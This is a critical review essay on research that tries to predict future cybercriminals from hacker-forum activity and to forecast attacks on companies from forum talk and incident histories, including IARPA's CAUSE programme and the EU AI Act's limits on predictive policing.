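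Hughes and colleagues looked for key actors in discussions with many posts and positive replies, so a model trained on the resulting list was bound to find that key actors get a lot of replies. Less popular offenders, who may be no less dangerous, had little chance of getting on the list.

Hughes and colleagues grouped members by how their posting rose and fell over their first five years. In one group of 55 very active members, whose posting on general topics rose and then settled at a lower level, 17 (31%) were key actors, compared with 0.1% of all active members. But nobody can place a person in that group until most of the five years have passed. By then the seventeen-year-old is about 22, and it is too late to reach him early.

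Of the 34 key actors on HackForums who had posted for at least four years, most asked more than half of their questions in their first two years. If future key actors go through a phase of asking for help, that might be a good time to offer it. But Pastrana and colleagues did not compare these key actors with ordinary members, and beginners of every kind ask questions.

Both teams also named new suspects. Pastrana and colleagues pooled 285 accounts that the regression rated at 10% or more, that belonged to the group with the highest share of key actors, or that had direct links to at least three key actors. They kept the 80 whose discussions shared enough words with the key actors', including at least two hacking terms, and read their posts. All 80 were offering or asking for things like malware, booters or stolen accounts. The researchers admit that even reading the posts doesn't establish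 who is committing crimes, and that proof is a matter for the police. Someone who asks where to buy a booter may be a long way from becoming a serious hacker. There is also no figure for how many of the other 205 accounts, or of any 80 equally busy members, would have turned out to be posting about the same things.

Hughes and colleagues applied six techniques to members of the forum MPGH. At least three techniques picked out each of 63 members, and 49 of those (78%) shared enough of the key actors' technical vocabulary to count as confirmed. Requiring four techniques to agree left 29 members, 24 of them (83%) confirmed. The confirmed share rose only slightly, perhaps because the techniques drew on much the same data and made many of the same mistakes. Sharing a vocabulary is also weak confirmation on a forum where everybody discusses the same tools.

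### Could court records settle the matter?

A better test would use people whose cases have reached court, but *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) shows how hard that is. The study searched 23 forums for 836 online names used by 480 indicted cybercriminals. It found accounts with identical names for 380 of them, but only 25, or 3% of all the names searched, had an account that was clearly used to trade in the thing that led to the charges.

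Three forums had hidden 34 profiles in total, and five had apparently deleted posts by some of the people the researchers were looking for. If forums remove such material after an arrest, a model trained on what remains will learn mostly from less important members. Researchers could avoid this by saving their own copies over time, but careful criminals would still be hard to follow across sites because they use a different name on each one.

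Some criminals don't post where researchers look. *Entanglement*, by Paquet-Clouston, García and colleagues (2022), covers a legal Russian- and English-language forum about internet marketing. At least 7.2% of its members had also posted on cybercrime forums, and the true share is probably higher because the researchers matched people by username. On the marketing forum, these members' posts looked almost the same as everybody else's. Three of the forum's users had helped to spread a program that infected nearly 800,000 Russian phones, and they used the forum for ordinary business such as ordering texts for their websites.

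So the signs that are useful on a hacking forum may disappear when the same people move to a respectable site. A model could still find the busiest sellers on HackForums, but it would be poor at identifying who is behind the attacks.

### Predicting private contacts

Serious business on forums tends to move into private messages, which outsiders can see only when somebody leaks them. If researchers could predict who would be contacted in private, they might notice a member's progress earlier. In *Under the Underground*, Overdorf, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) tried to predict this using leaks from nulled.io and two German-language forums for stolen payment cards, Carders and L33tCrew.

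Their model learned from several weeks of leaked data which public posts attract private messages, then made predictions for a later period using only public posts. The leaks don't record which message answers which post, and when the researchers read 330 pairs of posts and messages, they could tell whether the message answered the post in only 175. So they used timing instead. Messages to a member surge in the hours after he posts and then drop quickly, so a message that arrives soon after a post is probably a reply to it. The researchers scored each post by the messages that followed it, giving more weight to prompt ones, and counted posts above a chosen threshold as having attracted a private message.

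Within one forum, the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.77. The model did better when any later message to the author counted, but then it was mostly identifying members who get a lot of messages. When it was trained on Carders and tested on L33tCrew, the AUC fell to 0.60, although the two forums shared a language and a trade. This is a serious limitation because the forums analysts most want to understand have no leaked data to train on. The researchers also excluded any post whose author had started another within 12 hours, which probably removed many posts by the busiest traders.

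The model can't predict who will write to whom privately. Public discussions give little indication of this, because fewer than 5% of members who took part in the same one ever wrote to each other privately. Sending a private message is also not a crime. Overdorf and colleagues recommend their method only for deciding which posts an analyst should read first.

Hoheisel and colleagues looked for a link between private messages and what members write in public. Members with many grey posts were the most likely to have sent private messages, ahead of those with many criminal posts. Members who mostly post about crime sent 51% of their private messages to members who mostly write grey posts. But the latter group made up about 46% of the people in the analysis, so choosing recipients at random would have given nearly the same result, and the figure is little evidence of a hidden market.

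Amadou and colleagues built HADES, a system that turns each member's posts into a list of numbers representing their meaning, then groups members who write about similar things. Despite the paper's subtitle, it does not predict private messages. They compared it with Louvain, a standard method that groups members by who replies in whose discussions. Among 16,111 active HackForums users in 2017, Louvain left more than a third on their own. By 2019 it had put 3,966 users into one community, 3,416 of whom had been on their own in 2017. HADES had already placed about 53% of these users in a group that it labelled "Hacking & Security".

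Amadou and colleagues present this as detecting a community up to a year before it becomes visible. Judging it as a forecast would require knowing how many members of the 2017 group did not join the later community. On a forum devoted to hacking, a group with that label is likely to be large and would contain part of almost any community that formed later. The data also included no information about offences, so at best HADES predicted that people with a shared interest would end up in the same discussions.

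### What the police do with young people at risk

Cyber Choices, a programme run by Britain's National Crime Agency, tries to steer people away from cybercrime by explaining the law and pointing them towards legal uses of their skills. In one campaign, the agency paid for articles on three British gaming websites to tell players that using booters is illegal. The agency didn't need to predict which individuals would offend, only to believe that more future offenders read those sites than read most others. Readers who were never going to offend lost a few minutes at most. Hughes and colleagues, who describe the campaign, do not report whether readers behaved differently afterwards.

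Acting on a list of key actors would demand much more. The accounts are pseudonymous, so the police would have to investigate to identify someone before they could offer him a course. Pastrana and colleagues say their aim is to help young people early, not to pursue offenders. They also point out that contact with the criminal justice system can do harm, for instance to job prospects. A police visit could greatly help a boy on the edge of serious crime, but it may frighten one who was only curious without helping him, and the models can't yet tell the two apart.

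Hack_Right, a Dutch scheme, avoids this difficulty by working with young people who have already been caught for a hacking offence, usually their first. It combines making amends with training in what is legal, often with the help of IT companies and professional security researchers. It depends on a narrower forecast, that a first offender might offend again. Dutch researchers evaluated the scheme with a qualitative study of how it worked in practice. Such a study can help improve the scheme, but it cannot show that participants reoffend less than they otherwise would have.

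Proving that would take more participants than such schemes can easily recruit. If a fifth of young hackers normally reoffended and a programme halved that, researchers would need about 200 participants and 200 similar people outside the programme to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to detect the reoffending, which may be harder if a course on computer law has taught participants how to hide it. The young people who agree to take part are probably those most ready to stop, and researchers could deal with this by choosing participants at random from those eligible.

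### What European law forbids

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned the use of an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling that person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. It also bans selling such a system or putting it into service for that purpose. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about someone, such as their behaviour or interests.

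An exception covers systems that support a human's assessment of whether a person is involved in a criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity.

If a system gave the seventeen-year-old a hacking risk score based on school records and gaming habits, and the police relied on that score alone, the ban would clearly apply. If an officer already had evidence that someone sold a trojan and used AI to sort through his 4,000 posts, the exception should apply, because the facts came first and a human is making the assessment. A key-actor model is harder to classify. It evaluates people automatically from their behaviour, which is profiling, but some of that behaviour may be an advertisement for stolen accounts, which is a fact directly linked to a crime. Whether the ban applied would depend largely on whether the police acted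 on the advertisement or on the score.

The word "solely" leaves room for argument. A police force could add one other piece of information to a profile and argue that its assessment no longer relies solely on profiling. The Act would still regulate such a system, because it classes police tools that assess the risk of offending, but not solely by profiling, as high-risk and requires safeguards such as human oversight.

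The ban also applies only to predictions about individuals, not to forecasts about companies, software flaws or the number of attacks next month. The Act exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research, and those used exclusively for national security. It doesn't govern British policing, so it doesn't apply to Cyber Choices. Nor does it cover a teacher who scores a questionnaire by hand, because he isn't using an AI system, though scoring by hand wouldn't make his forecast more accurate.

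## Does talk on hacker forums give warning of attacks?

A member's posts are a poor guide to whether he will become a serious hacker, but they might still help to forecast attacks. If enough hackers discuss their tools before using them, the talk on a forum may change before the attacks begin. Calder Freight could then prepare for a wave of malicious emails without knowing who will send them.

In January 2015 IARPA announced CAUSE, its forecasting programme, as a contest to test this idea. According to IARPA's *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE) Proposers' Day* (2015), the programme aimed to forecast or detect attacks hours to weeks earlier than existing methods could.

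In Federal News Network's *Forecasting cyber attacks not a rainy day goal for Intel community*, IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, listed traces that attackers leave as they prepare, such as chatter, the web searches they run while mapping a network, and the black market prices of attack tools. IARPA already had a programme that forecast disease outbreaks and political unrest from public data, such as signs that people with flu were cancelling dinner dates and looking up their symptoms.

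The comparison with flu is imperfect because few people hide having flu, whereas hackers have good reason to keep quiet. Flu also affects millions of people, while a single company may log only a dozen attacks of a given kind in a month.

### How the contest worked

The programme page, *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE)*, lists four main contractors: BAE Systems, Charles River Analytics, Leidos and the University of Southern California. BAE Systems' *Developing cyber attack prediction capability for IARPA* (2016) puts its contract at about $11.4 million. The California team called its system EFFECT. Its partners included Arizona State University and a Lockheed Martin laboratory, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Learning to Predict Cyber Attacks*. Researchers at Arizona State built DARKMENTION, the warning system whose July 2017 results appear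 earlier, so both systems came from the same team.

IARPA (2015) told bidders that they could choose their own outside data, provided that anyone could get it, if necessary for a fee. Experts could help to build and train the software, but nobody could write, guide or filter the warnings. Each warning had to state a probability, the type of attack, the target, the expected date and, if possible, the attacker. Teams also had to record the evidence behind each warning.

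IARPA illustrated the scoring with an invented attack on a company on 4 August. A team that warned on 1 August of a 25% chance of this type of attack on that company on that date would get a probability score of 1 − (1 − 0.25)² = 0.44, where 1 is perfect. It would also earn 2.5 points out of 4 for quality: one for the right type, one for the right date, half a point for naming the company but not the computer or the flaw, and none for the attacker, whom it didn't name.

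The team's lead time would be nine days, because IARPA counted from the warning to the report, not to the attack. Even a warning sent on 6 August, two days after the attack, would have had a lead time of four days. IARPA therefore also measured "utility time", which ended at the attack, to distinguish forecasts from early detection.

IARPA set ambitious targets when it announced the programme. By the end of the first phase, teams were to warn of half the attacks, with fewer than half of their warnings false. By the end of the third, they were to warn of 80% of attacks, with fewer than 10% of their warnings false.

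### What the companies recorded as an attack

Participating companies supplied the record of actual attacks from their own logs, which avoids many of the missing attacks and wrong dates found in databases built from news reports.

*DARKMENTION* used more than 500 records from two companies, a defence contractor (called Armstrong in the paper) and a financial firm (called Dexter). The records covered three kinds of event: an email with a malicious attachment or link, an employee's visit to a malicious web address, and malicious software on an employee's computer.

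Most of these events are small. If Calder's antivirus software removes spyware from a dispatcher's laptop, that counts as one attack, and so does the arrival of an email that could have led to ransomware across the whole company. IARPA did not plan to weight the scores by severity, so a good score in CAUSE would show that a system could forecast routine trouble, but might show little about its ability to forecast the rare attacks that do the most damage.

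Robert Rahmer, the programme's manager, told Daly (2019) that the researchers had learned how subjectively security staff detect, classify and report events. This had made it hard to turn the companies' records into a consistent list.

The teams also received the records late. IARPA planned to update the list monthly and to send each draft about two weeks after the month had ended, so a contestant forecasting the first week of September might have no records later than July. Calder's own security manager would know how many attacks came yesterday. Outside signals, such as forum posts, could therefore beat simple forecasts more easily in the contest than inside a company, because the contest's simple forecasts relied on out-of-date records.

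### Rules that link forum talk to attacks

DARKMENTION started with posts on more than 400 forums and marketplaces. Software removed discussions of drugs, weapons and other irrelevant topics, then searched the rest for CVE numbers, the public identifiers of software flaws. It looked up the products each flaw affected, such as Microsoft Office. It also checked each flaw against a list the researchers had compiled by hand from security companies' reports, showing which flaws state hacking groups favoured.

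The system then learned rules of the form "if forum members mention flaws in product X, company Y will suffer an attack of type Z in exactly *n* days, with probability *p*". As an invented example, suppose forum members mentioned flaws in Microsoft Office on 40 days last year, and Calder received a malicious email exactly three days after 18 of them. The probability is 18 ÷ 40, or 45%. With only 40 cases the estimate is uncertain, and one standard deviation either way gives a range of about 37% to 53%.

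The system kept a rule only if the lower end of its range was above the chance of an attack on a random day. If Calder received malicious emails on 30% of all days, the system would keep this rule, because the lower end of its range is 37%. It would then check the forums daily, and each time someone mentioned an Office flaw, it would warn Calder to expect malicious emails three days later. Rules could also predict several attacks at once, so a single day could bring several warnings.

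This design lets an analyst see why a warning appeared by tracing it back to the rule, and then to the posts that triggered the rule. If the posts are about a product that Calder doesn't use, the analyst can ignore the warning.

The researchers counted a warning as correct only if an attack of the right type occurred on the exact day it predicted. They paired warnings with attacks one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method. If the system issued three warnings of one type for a Tuesday and the company logged two attacks of that type, two warnings counted as correct and one as false.

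In August 2017, Armstrong found malicious software on its computers 18 times, and DARKMENTION issued 45 warnings of such events. Nine were correct, so its precision was 9 ÷ 45 = 0.20 and its recall was 9 ÷ 18 = 0.50. Its F1 score, which is twice the number of correct warnings divided by the total number of warnings and attacks, was 18 ÷ 63 = 0.286. The random baseline had an average F1 score of 0.217. It issued about nine warnings and got about three right, so its precision, at 0.324, was much higher than DARKMENTION's.

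However, a random generator is a weak baseline. If Armstrong had simply expected one malware event every day in August, it would have had 31 warnings. If the 18 events fell on seven different days, seven warnings would have been correct and the F1 score would have been 14 ÷ 49, or 0.286, the same as DARKMENTION's. If they fell on eight or more days, the daily warnings would have scored higher. Eighteen events scattered at random over the month would cover about 14 days, for an F1 score of 0.57. Real events cluster, so the true score was probably lower, but it would have to be half that to match DARKMENTION's.

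DARKMENTION beat its random baseline in 14 of 17 tests, each covering one type of attack at one company over a month or a week. If the two had been equally good, DARKMENTION would have won 14 or more tests less than 1% of the time, so its advantage over random guessing is probably real. But no test had more than 24 attacks, and at Dexter, where each test lasted a week, none had more than nine.

Much of DARKMENTION's advantage over the random generator came from issuing more warnings. Across the nine tests at Armstrong, it issued 174 warnings, of which 41 (24%) were correct. The random generator averaged about 73 warnings, of which 21 (29%) were correct. DARKMENTION caught nearly twice as many attacks, but its warnings were slightly less likely to be correct.

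Simple forecasts from a company's own history are a stronger baseline. *Predicting Cyber Events by Leveraging Hacker Sentiment* (Deb, Lerman and Ferrara, 2018) tested many signals, including an extended version of the forum rules, at two companies over seven months. Its "Organization A" is almost certainly Armstrong, because the monthly totals match Armstrong's to within two events. For malware in August 2017, a model that used only the company's past attacks issued 14 warnings and got 10 right, an F1 score of 0.61. A warning could be up to 21 hours off and still count as right, so this score isn't directly comparable with 0.286.

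The results for visits to malicious addresses allow a like-for-like comparison of the history-only model and the forum rules. Organization A had 10 such attacks in August. The history-only model issued six warnings, all correct, and the forum rules issued eight, of which four were correct. The forum rules came first in one of the 42 monthly tests. That month had a single attack, and the rules had issued 15 warnings.

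### Counting words

EFFECT relied on the amount of talk. In *Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks*, Goyal, Hossain and colleagues (2018) used software to count how often each of 50 keywords, such as "0day", "exploits" and "vpn", appeared each day on about 300 forums and markets, on Twitter and on about 70 security blogs. This gave them 150 daily series, one for each keyword on each type of source. They added counts of newly published flaws in various products and the daily traffic to ten honeypots, for a total of 285 candidate signals.

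They fed these signals into two kinds of forecasting model. The simpler is called ARIMAX, and in outline it works like this:

expected attacks today = constant + (weights × recent daily attacks) + (weights × recent forecasting errors) + (weight × outside signal)

The model learns the weights from past data. If attacks have been running at two a day and the forecasts have lately been too low, it raises its estimate. It then adjusts the estimate using a forum signal, such as the number of posts that mention "oracle". The baseline was the same model without the forum signal, which is an ordinary ARIMA model that uses only the company's attack history.

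The second kind was a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a small neural network that goes through the series day by day and learns which earlier values to keep in memory. It can pick up patterns that a weighted sum can't, such as a keyword that matters only when its count is very high, but it needs more data.

The researchers forecast a month at a time for the two companies and three types of attack, which makes six tests. A warning had to fall within 21 hours of a malware event, 33 hours of a malicious email or 39 hours of a visit to a malicious address. This is the best signal for each test, with F1 scores out of 100:

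| Attack and company | ARIMAX: best signal | F1 | Neural network: best signal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious address, A | forums: "oracle" | 19.05 | Twitter: "trojan" | 48.00 |
| Malicious address, B | blogs: "oracle" | 34.69 | forums: "account" | 50.50 |
| Malware, A | flaws in GraphicsMagick | 38.46 | Twitter: "0day" | 49.66 |
| Malware, B | none (history only) | 62.22 | Twitter: "windows7" | 61.91 |
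| Malicious email, A | flaws in Apple OS X | 51.34 | flaws in Fedora | 65.30 |
| Malicious email, B | none (history only) | 32.40 | Twitter: "phishing" | 43.12 |

The neural networks scored between 43 and 65, which is respectable for forecasts of particular days. But in two of the six ARIMAX tests, no outside signal did better than the company's own history. For malware at company B, the history-only ARIMA model scored slightly higher than the best neural network, although the researchers had 285 signals to choose from.

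Hacker forums gave the best signal in only two of the twelve cases. Twitter did in four, and security experts wrote much of what EFFECT collected from Twitter. So even if the signals in the table are real, they reflect defenders' conversations as much as attackers'. Defenders tend to talk about attacks that have already started elsewhere, but their posts could still help a company that hasn't been hit yet.

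Goyal and colleagues mostly present the value of a signal as "lift", the F1 score with the signal divided by the score without it. For visits to malicious addresses, some lifts exceeded 15. They were this large because the baseline was close to zero, and the researchers note that a poor baseline makes a large lift easy to achieve. A model whose F1 score rises from 0.03 to 0.45 has a lift of 15 but still produces more false alarms and misses than correct warnings.

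### With 285 signals, some will fit by chance

If none of the 285 signals were related to attacks, and each had a one in 100 chance of noticeably improving a month's forecast by luck, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁵, or about 94%. A researcher who tried all of them and reported only the best would therefore nearly always report an improvement that was due to luck.

The researchers tried every delay from 0 to 30 days for each signal and kept the one that fitted the attacks best, which made chance matches more likely. That gives 285 × 31 = 8,835 combinations for each of the six tests. Neighbouring delays give similar results, so these amount to fewer than 8,835 independent chances of a match, but far more than 285.

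They then picked the signals with the highest lift and found that these beat the baseline on average every time. We would expect the same from the best of many useless signals. To tell whether a signal is useful, they would have to choose it using data from some months and test it, unchanged, on later months.

There is some reason to doubt the signals that scored best. Goyal and colleagues found that counts of newly published flaws in Red Hat products improved forecasts of visits to malicious addresses at company B. Red Hat makes a version of the Linux operating system, but the researchers note that both companies used Microsoft products. The highest score in the table came from using flaws in Fedora, another version of Linux, to predict malicious emails at company A. The researchers also note that malicious emails don't need a software flaw to work.

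The working week may explain the connection. Vulnerability databases publish mostly on working days, which is also when employees open most of their emails, so a count of Linux flaws could roughly indicate whether it is a working day. If so, the company could get the same benefit from a calendar, and a forecaster who believed that the flaws themselves mattered would be surprised when the publication schedule changed.

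The best keywords mostly differed between the two companies. This could be due to chance or, as Goyal and colleagues suggest, to their method recognising each company's particular weaknesses. The few signals that worked at both companies are better evidence of a real effect. Mentions of "account" and "hack" were the two best forum signals for malicious addresses at both, plausibly because talk of stolen accounts rises along with malicious web pages that steal passwords.

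### Does the mood on a forum change before attacks?

Deb and colleagues tried a different signal, the mood of the posts, because hackers' collective mood might shift before they attack. They used three programs that look for positive and negative words to score 432,060 English posts, written on 113 forums between January 2016 and January 2018. For each forum and program, they averaged the scores by day and then smoothed the averages over seven days.

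These programs were a doubtful choice because they were designed for ordinary writing such as social media posts. Deb and colleagues admit that slang, sarcasm, computer code and technical phrases such as "dead link" can cause errors in the programs' results.

Combining 113 forums, three programs and 31 possible delays gave 10,509 possible mood signals for each type of attack at each company. For company B, the researchers list 11 combinations of forum, program and delay whose correlation with attacks had a p-value below 0.0001, meaning that a correlation this strong would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. They tested about 31,500 correlations for that company, so chance alone would produce about three if each day's mood were independent of the day before, as the standard calculation assumes. But a seven-day average is bound to resemble the previous day's, so the number to expect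 by chance is higher, perhaps much higher.

The strongest correlation on the list is 0.85, between the mood on forum 159 and malicious emails 14 days later, but its p-value implies that it is based on only about 18 days of data. The direction of the correlation also differs between forums. Higher mood scores on forum 264 correlated with more malware at company B about two weeks later, while higher scores on forum 219 correlated with less.

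The 11 combinations cover seven pairs of a forum and an attack type. Only two of these pairs, forums 264 and 219 for malware, appeared among the five best signals in the seven months of testing. Forum 84, which the researchers had singled out as promising for malware, never did, and neither did forum 159 for malicious emails at company B.

A mood signal came first in 15 of the 42 monthly tests (36%). Deb and colleagues regard this as a success because mood often beat more sophisticated systems. But the winning forum varied from month to month, and nobody could have known beforehand which one to follow. At least 18 forums appear in the monthly results, alongside five other models, and testing that many forums made it more likely that one would win by luck.

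Simple forecasts did better, winning 23 of the 42 tests. A model based on the company's past attacks won six, and one that gave each day of the week its own attack rate won 17. Some of the mood signals reached high recall by warning about nearly everything. In December, one forum's mood produced 80 warnings of malware at company A, which caught all 13 events but included 67 false alarms.

The mood signals also weakened over time, winning 11 of the 18 tests from July to September 2017 but only four of the 24 from October to January. The researchers suspect that forecasts of malicious emails at company A declined because some important forums had gone offline. Even a genuine signal may therefore be lost if its forum goes offline.

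### Who replies to whom

Another Arizona State group, Sarkar, Almukaynizi and colleagues, used the pattern of replies on 53 forums to predict whether Armstrong would log at least one attack on a given day (*Predicting enterprise cyber incidents using social network analysis*, 2018). Their data did not record who had replied to whom, so they reconstructed the replies from the order and timing of posts in each discussion.

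The researchers then identified "experts", members who had mentioned flaws in the products most discussed over the previous three months and had received replies from at least ten people. Their best signal, graph conductance, measures how easily someone who starts at an expert and follows replies at random would reach one of the other members active that day. A high value means experts and ordinary members are closely connected, which they took as a sign that a subject was catching on. The model used forum activity from about one to two weeks before the day it was predicting.

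For malicious emails, this signal gave a precision of 0.44, a recall of 0.65 and an F1 score of 0.53, compared with an F1 score of 0.37 for tossing a coin each day. For malware, the F1 score was 0.47, compared with 0.35 for the coin toss. Counting the day's discussions, without any network analysis, gave an F1 score of 0.50 for emails.

A coin flip is again too weak a baseline. Armstrong received malicious emails on 97 of 335 days, or 29%, so warning every day would give a precision of 0.29, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.45. The reply network's F1 score was about 0.08 higher, a small gain that may be real.

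The researchers got a better F1 score, 0.67, when they tested only the weeks with more than five malicious emails. But Calder learns which weeks those are only when they are over, and knowing in advance that a week would be busy would already give it most of the forecast it wanted.

They also compared experts with other members before three famous attacks of 2017, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak, and found that experts were involved in significantly more exchanges. Some difference was inevitable, because they defined experts partly by how many replies a member received. The more interesting result is that the difference was weaker in four other weeks, with a p-value close to 0.05. But three attacks are very few to generalise from.

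*Mining user interaction patterns in the darkweb to predict enterprise cyber incidents* (Sarkar, Almukaynizi and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to visits to malicious addresses and added a method that needs no attack records from the company. The method flags days of unusual forum activity as warnings. Its best AUC was 0.69, for one type of attack.

In this second study, the researchers found no keywords in the forum data that related directly to the name of their target company, Armstrong. Matheny had argued that attackers leave traces as they plan an attack on a particular victim, but if forum signals work, they may not depend on attackers discussing the victim by name.

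Forum talk could still be connected with attacks on the company in more general ways. A discussion may spread a tool that hackers then use against thousands of firms, including Armstrong, or a newly published flaw may set off both the talk and the attacks. In either case, the forums would give some warning of the general level of danger, but Calder would get much the same warning as the haulier across the road. Forum talk may be more useful for forecasting which flaws attackers will use. Rahmer told Daly that one such method was showing promise.

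### Most attacks never reach the logs

The EFFECT team later found that its task was also hard because a company's defences stop most attacks, and the few that get through are less predictable than the attempts as a whole.

Suppose that hackers send Calder 2,000 malicious emails on a quiet day and 4,000 on a busy one, and that the mail filter lets through one in 1,000. A forecaster who saw the attempts would notice at once that they had doubled. But the log would contain only the emails that got through, which would average two on a quiet day and four on a busy one and vary a lot at random. For about a quarter of such pairs of days, the log would contain at least as many emails for the quiet day as for the busy one. Forum talk could therefore track the attempts perfectly and still look useless when compared with the log.

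Tavabi, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Challenges in Forecasting Malicious Events from Incomplete Data*, using emails sent to Armstrong and to their own institute in California. The institute's mail system recorded an average of 2,233 unwanted emails a day. The researchers call all of these malicious, but some were marketing. They removed emails first at random and then category by category, as a real filter would, and each time tried to forecast the number left in the next day's data.

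Forecasts from both the simple models and the neural networks got worse as fewer emails remained. The neural networks were clearly better on the full data but lost most of their advantage when little of it was left. Realistic filtering hurt the forecasts more than random removal did, probably because a real filter doesn't treat all emails alike and its own behaviour affects what gets through.

This affects every result from CAUSE. A system that forecasts logged attacks has to forecast both what hackers will attempt and what the company's defences will miss, and forum posts can help only with the first. Tavabi and colleagues partly remedied this by first forecasting the total number of unwanted emails and then using that forecast as a signal, which generally improved their forecasts of the filtered number. A company that wants early warning might therefore do well to start with the attacks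 it blocks, which it already records.

### What became of CAUSE

Rahmer told Daly in February 2019 that the research would end that March, and IARPA and its testers would then report their final analysis and the lessons learned. He described the signals from social media as promising but individually weak, and said the teams were still working out how to combine them. He hoped to know how accurate the forecasts were by the end of the programme.

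A search found no public copy of the final analysis, and IARPA's page about CAUSE summarises the aims but gives no results. The published scores therefore come from the contestants, who chose which systems, months and comparisons to report. *DARKMENTION* says its team reached the second phase, so IARPA must have thought the work worth continuing. But IARPA's evaluations combined the warnings from all of a team's models, so they would not show how much the forums had contributed.

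None of the 17 published tests of DARKMENTION met both of IARPA's first-phase targets, though two came very close, with a precision of exactly 0.50 and a recall above that. The comparison is slightly unfair because DARKMENTION was only one part of its team's entry. The later targets were to catch 80% of attacks with fewer than 10% of warnings false, which is far beyond the published results for either system.

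More recent research has mostly addressed related problems. *SENTINEL* (2025) looks for early signs of threats on Telegram. *Identification of Malicious Posts on the Dark Web Using Supervised Machine Learning* (2025) separates malicious posts from harmless ones, and *EventHunter* (2025) groups forum discussions into security events and ranks them. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that repeated the CAUSE forecasts on company logs, although one may exist.

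These studies would be difficult to repeat, because IARPA gave the logs to the contestants and the companies remain anonymous. New researchers would have to persuade companies to share at least a year of records. They would also need to specify their forum signals before the test months began, and to compare their forecasts with one based on the company's own recent attacks.

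## Can we forecast when attacks come and how many there will be?

In the CAUSE tests, simple forecasts based on a company's own attack history often beat forecasts based on forum talk. The simple forecasts use the number of past attacks to estimate the number to come, without considering who the hackers are. That estimate is useful to anyone deciding how many security staff to put on shift.

### Why last week's number helps

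If attacks arrived independently and at a constant average rate, last week's count would not help forecast next week's. For a company that averaged 20 attacks a week, the best forecast would always be 20, and the actual number would usually be within about five of that.

Attacks cluster in time. A gang may send the same malicious email to thousands of companies over several days, or attackers may spend weeks trying to exploit a newly published flaw. Some researchers model this with a Hawkes process, in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of another, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) cites two studies that found this model suited the clustering of cyber incidents.

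An autoregressive model is simpler. It assumes that an unusually high or low count partly carries over into the next period. Suppose Calder Freight averages 20 malware cases a week, and its records show that 60% of any excess carries over:

next week's forecast = 20 + 0.6 × (this week's count − 20)

After a week with 40 cases, the forecast is 32 for the next week, 27 for the second and 24 for the third. By the eighth week it is back to 20, so knowing about the bad week no longer helps. Forecasts further ahead have to rely on lasting patterns, such as steady growth or a yearly cycle.

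The 60% has to be estimated from past data, and a short record can't give a reliable estimate. In *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025) tried to forecast how often people would publicly mention, test for or exploit particular software flaws. They often had only 10 to 30 days of data for a flaw. After a spike, a more elaborate autoregressive model sometimes forecast negative numbers of sightings, and its margins of error became extremely wide. For very short series, they recommend a rolling average or a curve that decays from the last peak. They illustrate this with plots for three flaws but give no error figures, so it is more practical advice than a measured result.

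### One week ahead

In *Malware in the future?*, Bakdash, Hutchinson and colleagues (2018) studied 9,302 malware cases recorded over 366 weeks, about 25 a week, by a security team protecting American military agencies and their contractors. Analysts had checked the cases, so the data were unusually clean, with few false alarms. The counts were strongly clustered, with a variance 15 times their mean. The two would be equal if attacks were independent and came at a constant rate.

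The researchers forecast each week's total from the week before. They used a state-space model, which assumes that a hidden level drifts from week to week and that the recorded count varies randomly around it. Autoregressive models using the last one or three weeks did about as well.

| Average error, in cases per week | State-space model | Autoregressive model (one week) |
|---|---|---|
| All 366 weeks | 5.4 | 8.7 |
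| The 8 weeks with the most intense bursts | 25.5 | 37.8 |

They did not report how well a flat forecast of the seven-year average would have done. Based on the published mean and variance, its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, would have been an estimated 20 cases, compared with 13 for the autoregressive model and 8 for the state-space model.

Some of this improvement comes from growth in the security team's customer base. The number of customers it protected accounted for 70% of the variation in its yearly totals, so a manager who knew the customer numbers could have forecast much of the rise without modelling attacks.

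Bakdash and colleagues also measured the errors on the same weeks they had used to fit the models, and left tests on later weeks to future research. This probably favours the state-space model most, because it estimates a hidden level for every week and so has more freedom to fit those weeks closely. Its lead over the autoregressive model might shrink on new weeks.

Both models performed badly during bursts, which made up 36 of the 366 weeks. A model that relies on last week's count can detect that a burst has started but cannot predict one.

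### Thirty minutes ahead

Gurjar and Camp (2026), in *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*, tried to forecast surges in alerts, the automatic warnings that monitoring software raises about suspicious network traffic. They used 251 million alerts recorded at a large American public university between December 2024 and early February 2025. According to a survey they cite, often more than 90% of alerts are false, so this mainly forecasts the security team's workload.

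They calculated a smoothed alert rate for every minute, how fast it was changing and how unsteady the changes were. A machine-learning model then estimated whether the rate would exceed a threshold within the next 30 minutes, although one formula in the paper refers only to the next interval. The threshold was the rate exceeded in 5% of the training minutes. They trained the model on the first 70% of the period and tested it on the rest.

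The paper's abstract reports about 91% accuracy, 89% recall and 98% precision. Together, these figures would mean that about 70% of the tested minutes had a surge ahead, which doesn't fit a rare event. In the detailed results for each severity class of alert, accuracy ranges from 96% to 99.6%, precision from 89% to 97% and recall from 69% to 98.5%. These imply that only about 3% to 11% of the tested minutes had a surge ahead, so a program that never forecast a surge would have been right 89% to 97% of the time.

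The precision and recall are still far better than such a program could manage. But Gurjar and Camp did not compare their model with the obvious rule of forecasting a surge whenever one is already happening. For a surge lasting two hours, "a surge within the next 30 minutes" is the correct forecast at 149 minutes, 119 of them during the surge itself. The rule would get those 119 right and give one false warning, in the surge's last minute. It would have 80% recall and 99% precision without ever warning anybody before a surge began.

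The model may do better than this rule, but it too depends heavily on the current alert rate. Without that input, its F1 score for minor alerts fell from 0.934 to 0.024. A fairer test would score only the minutes when no surge was under way. Gurjar and Camp say their findings do not establish a general early-warning system.

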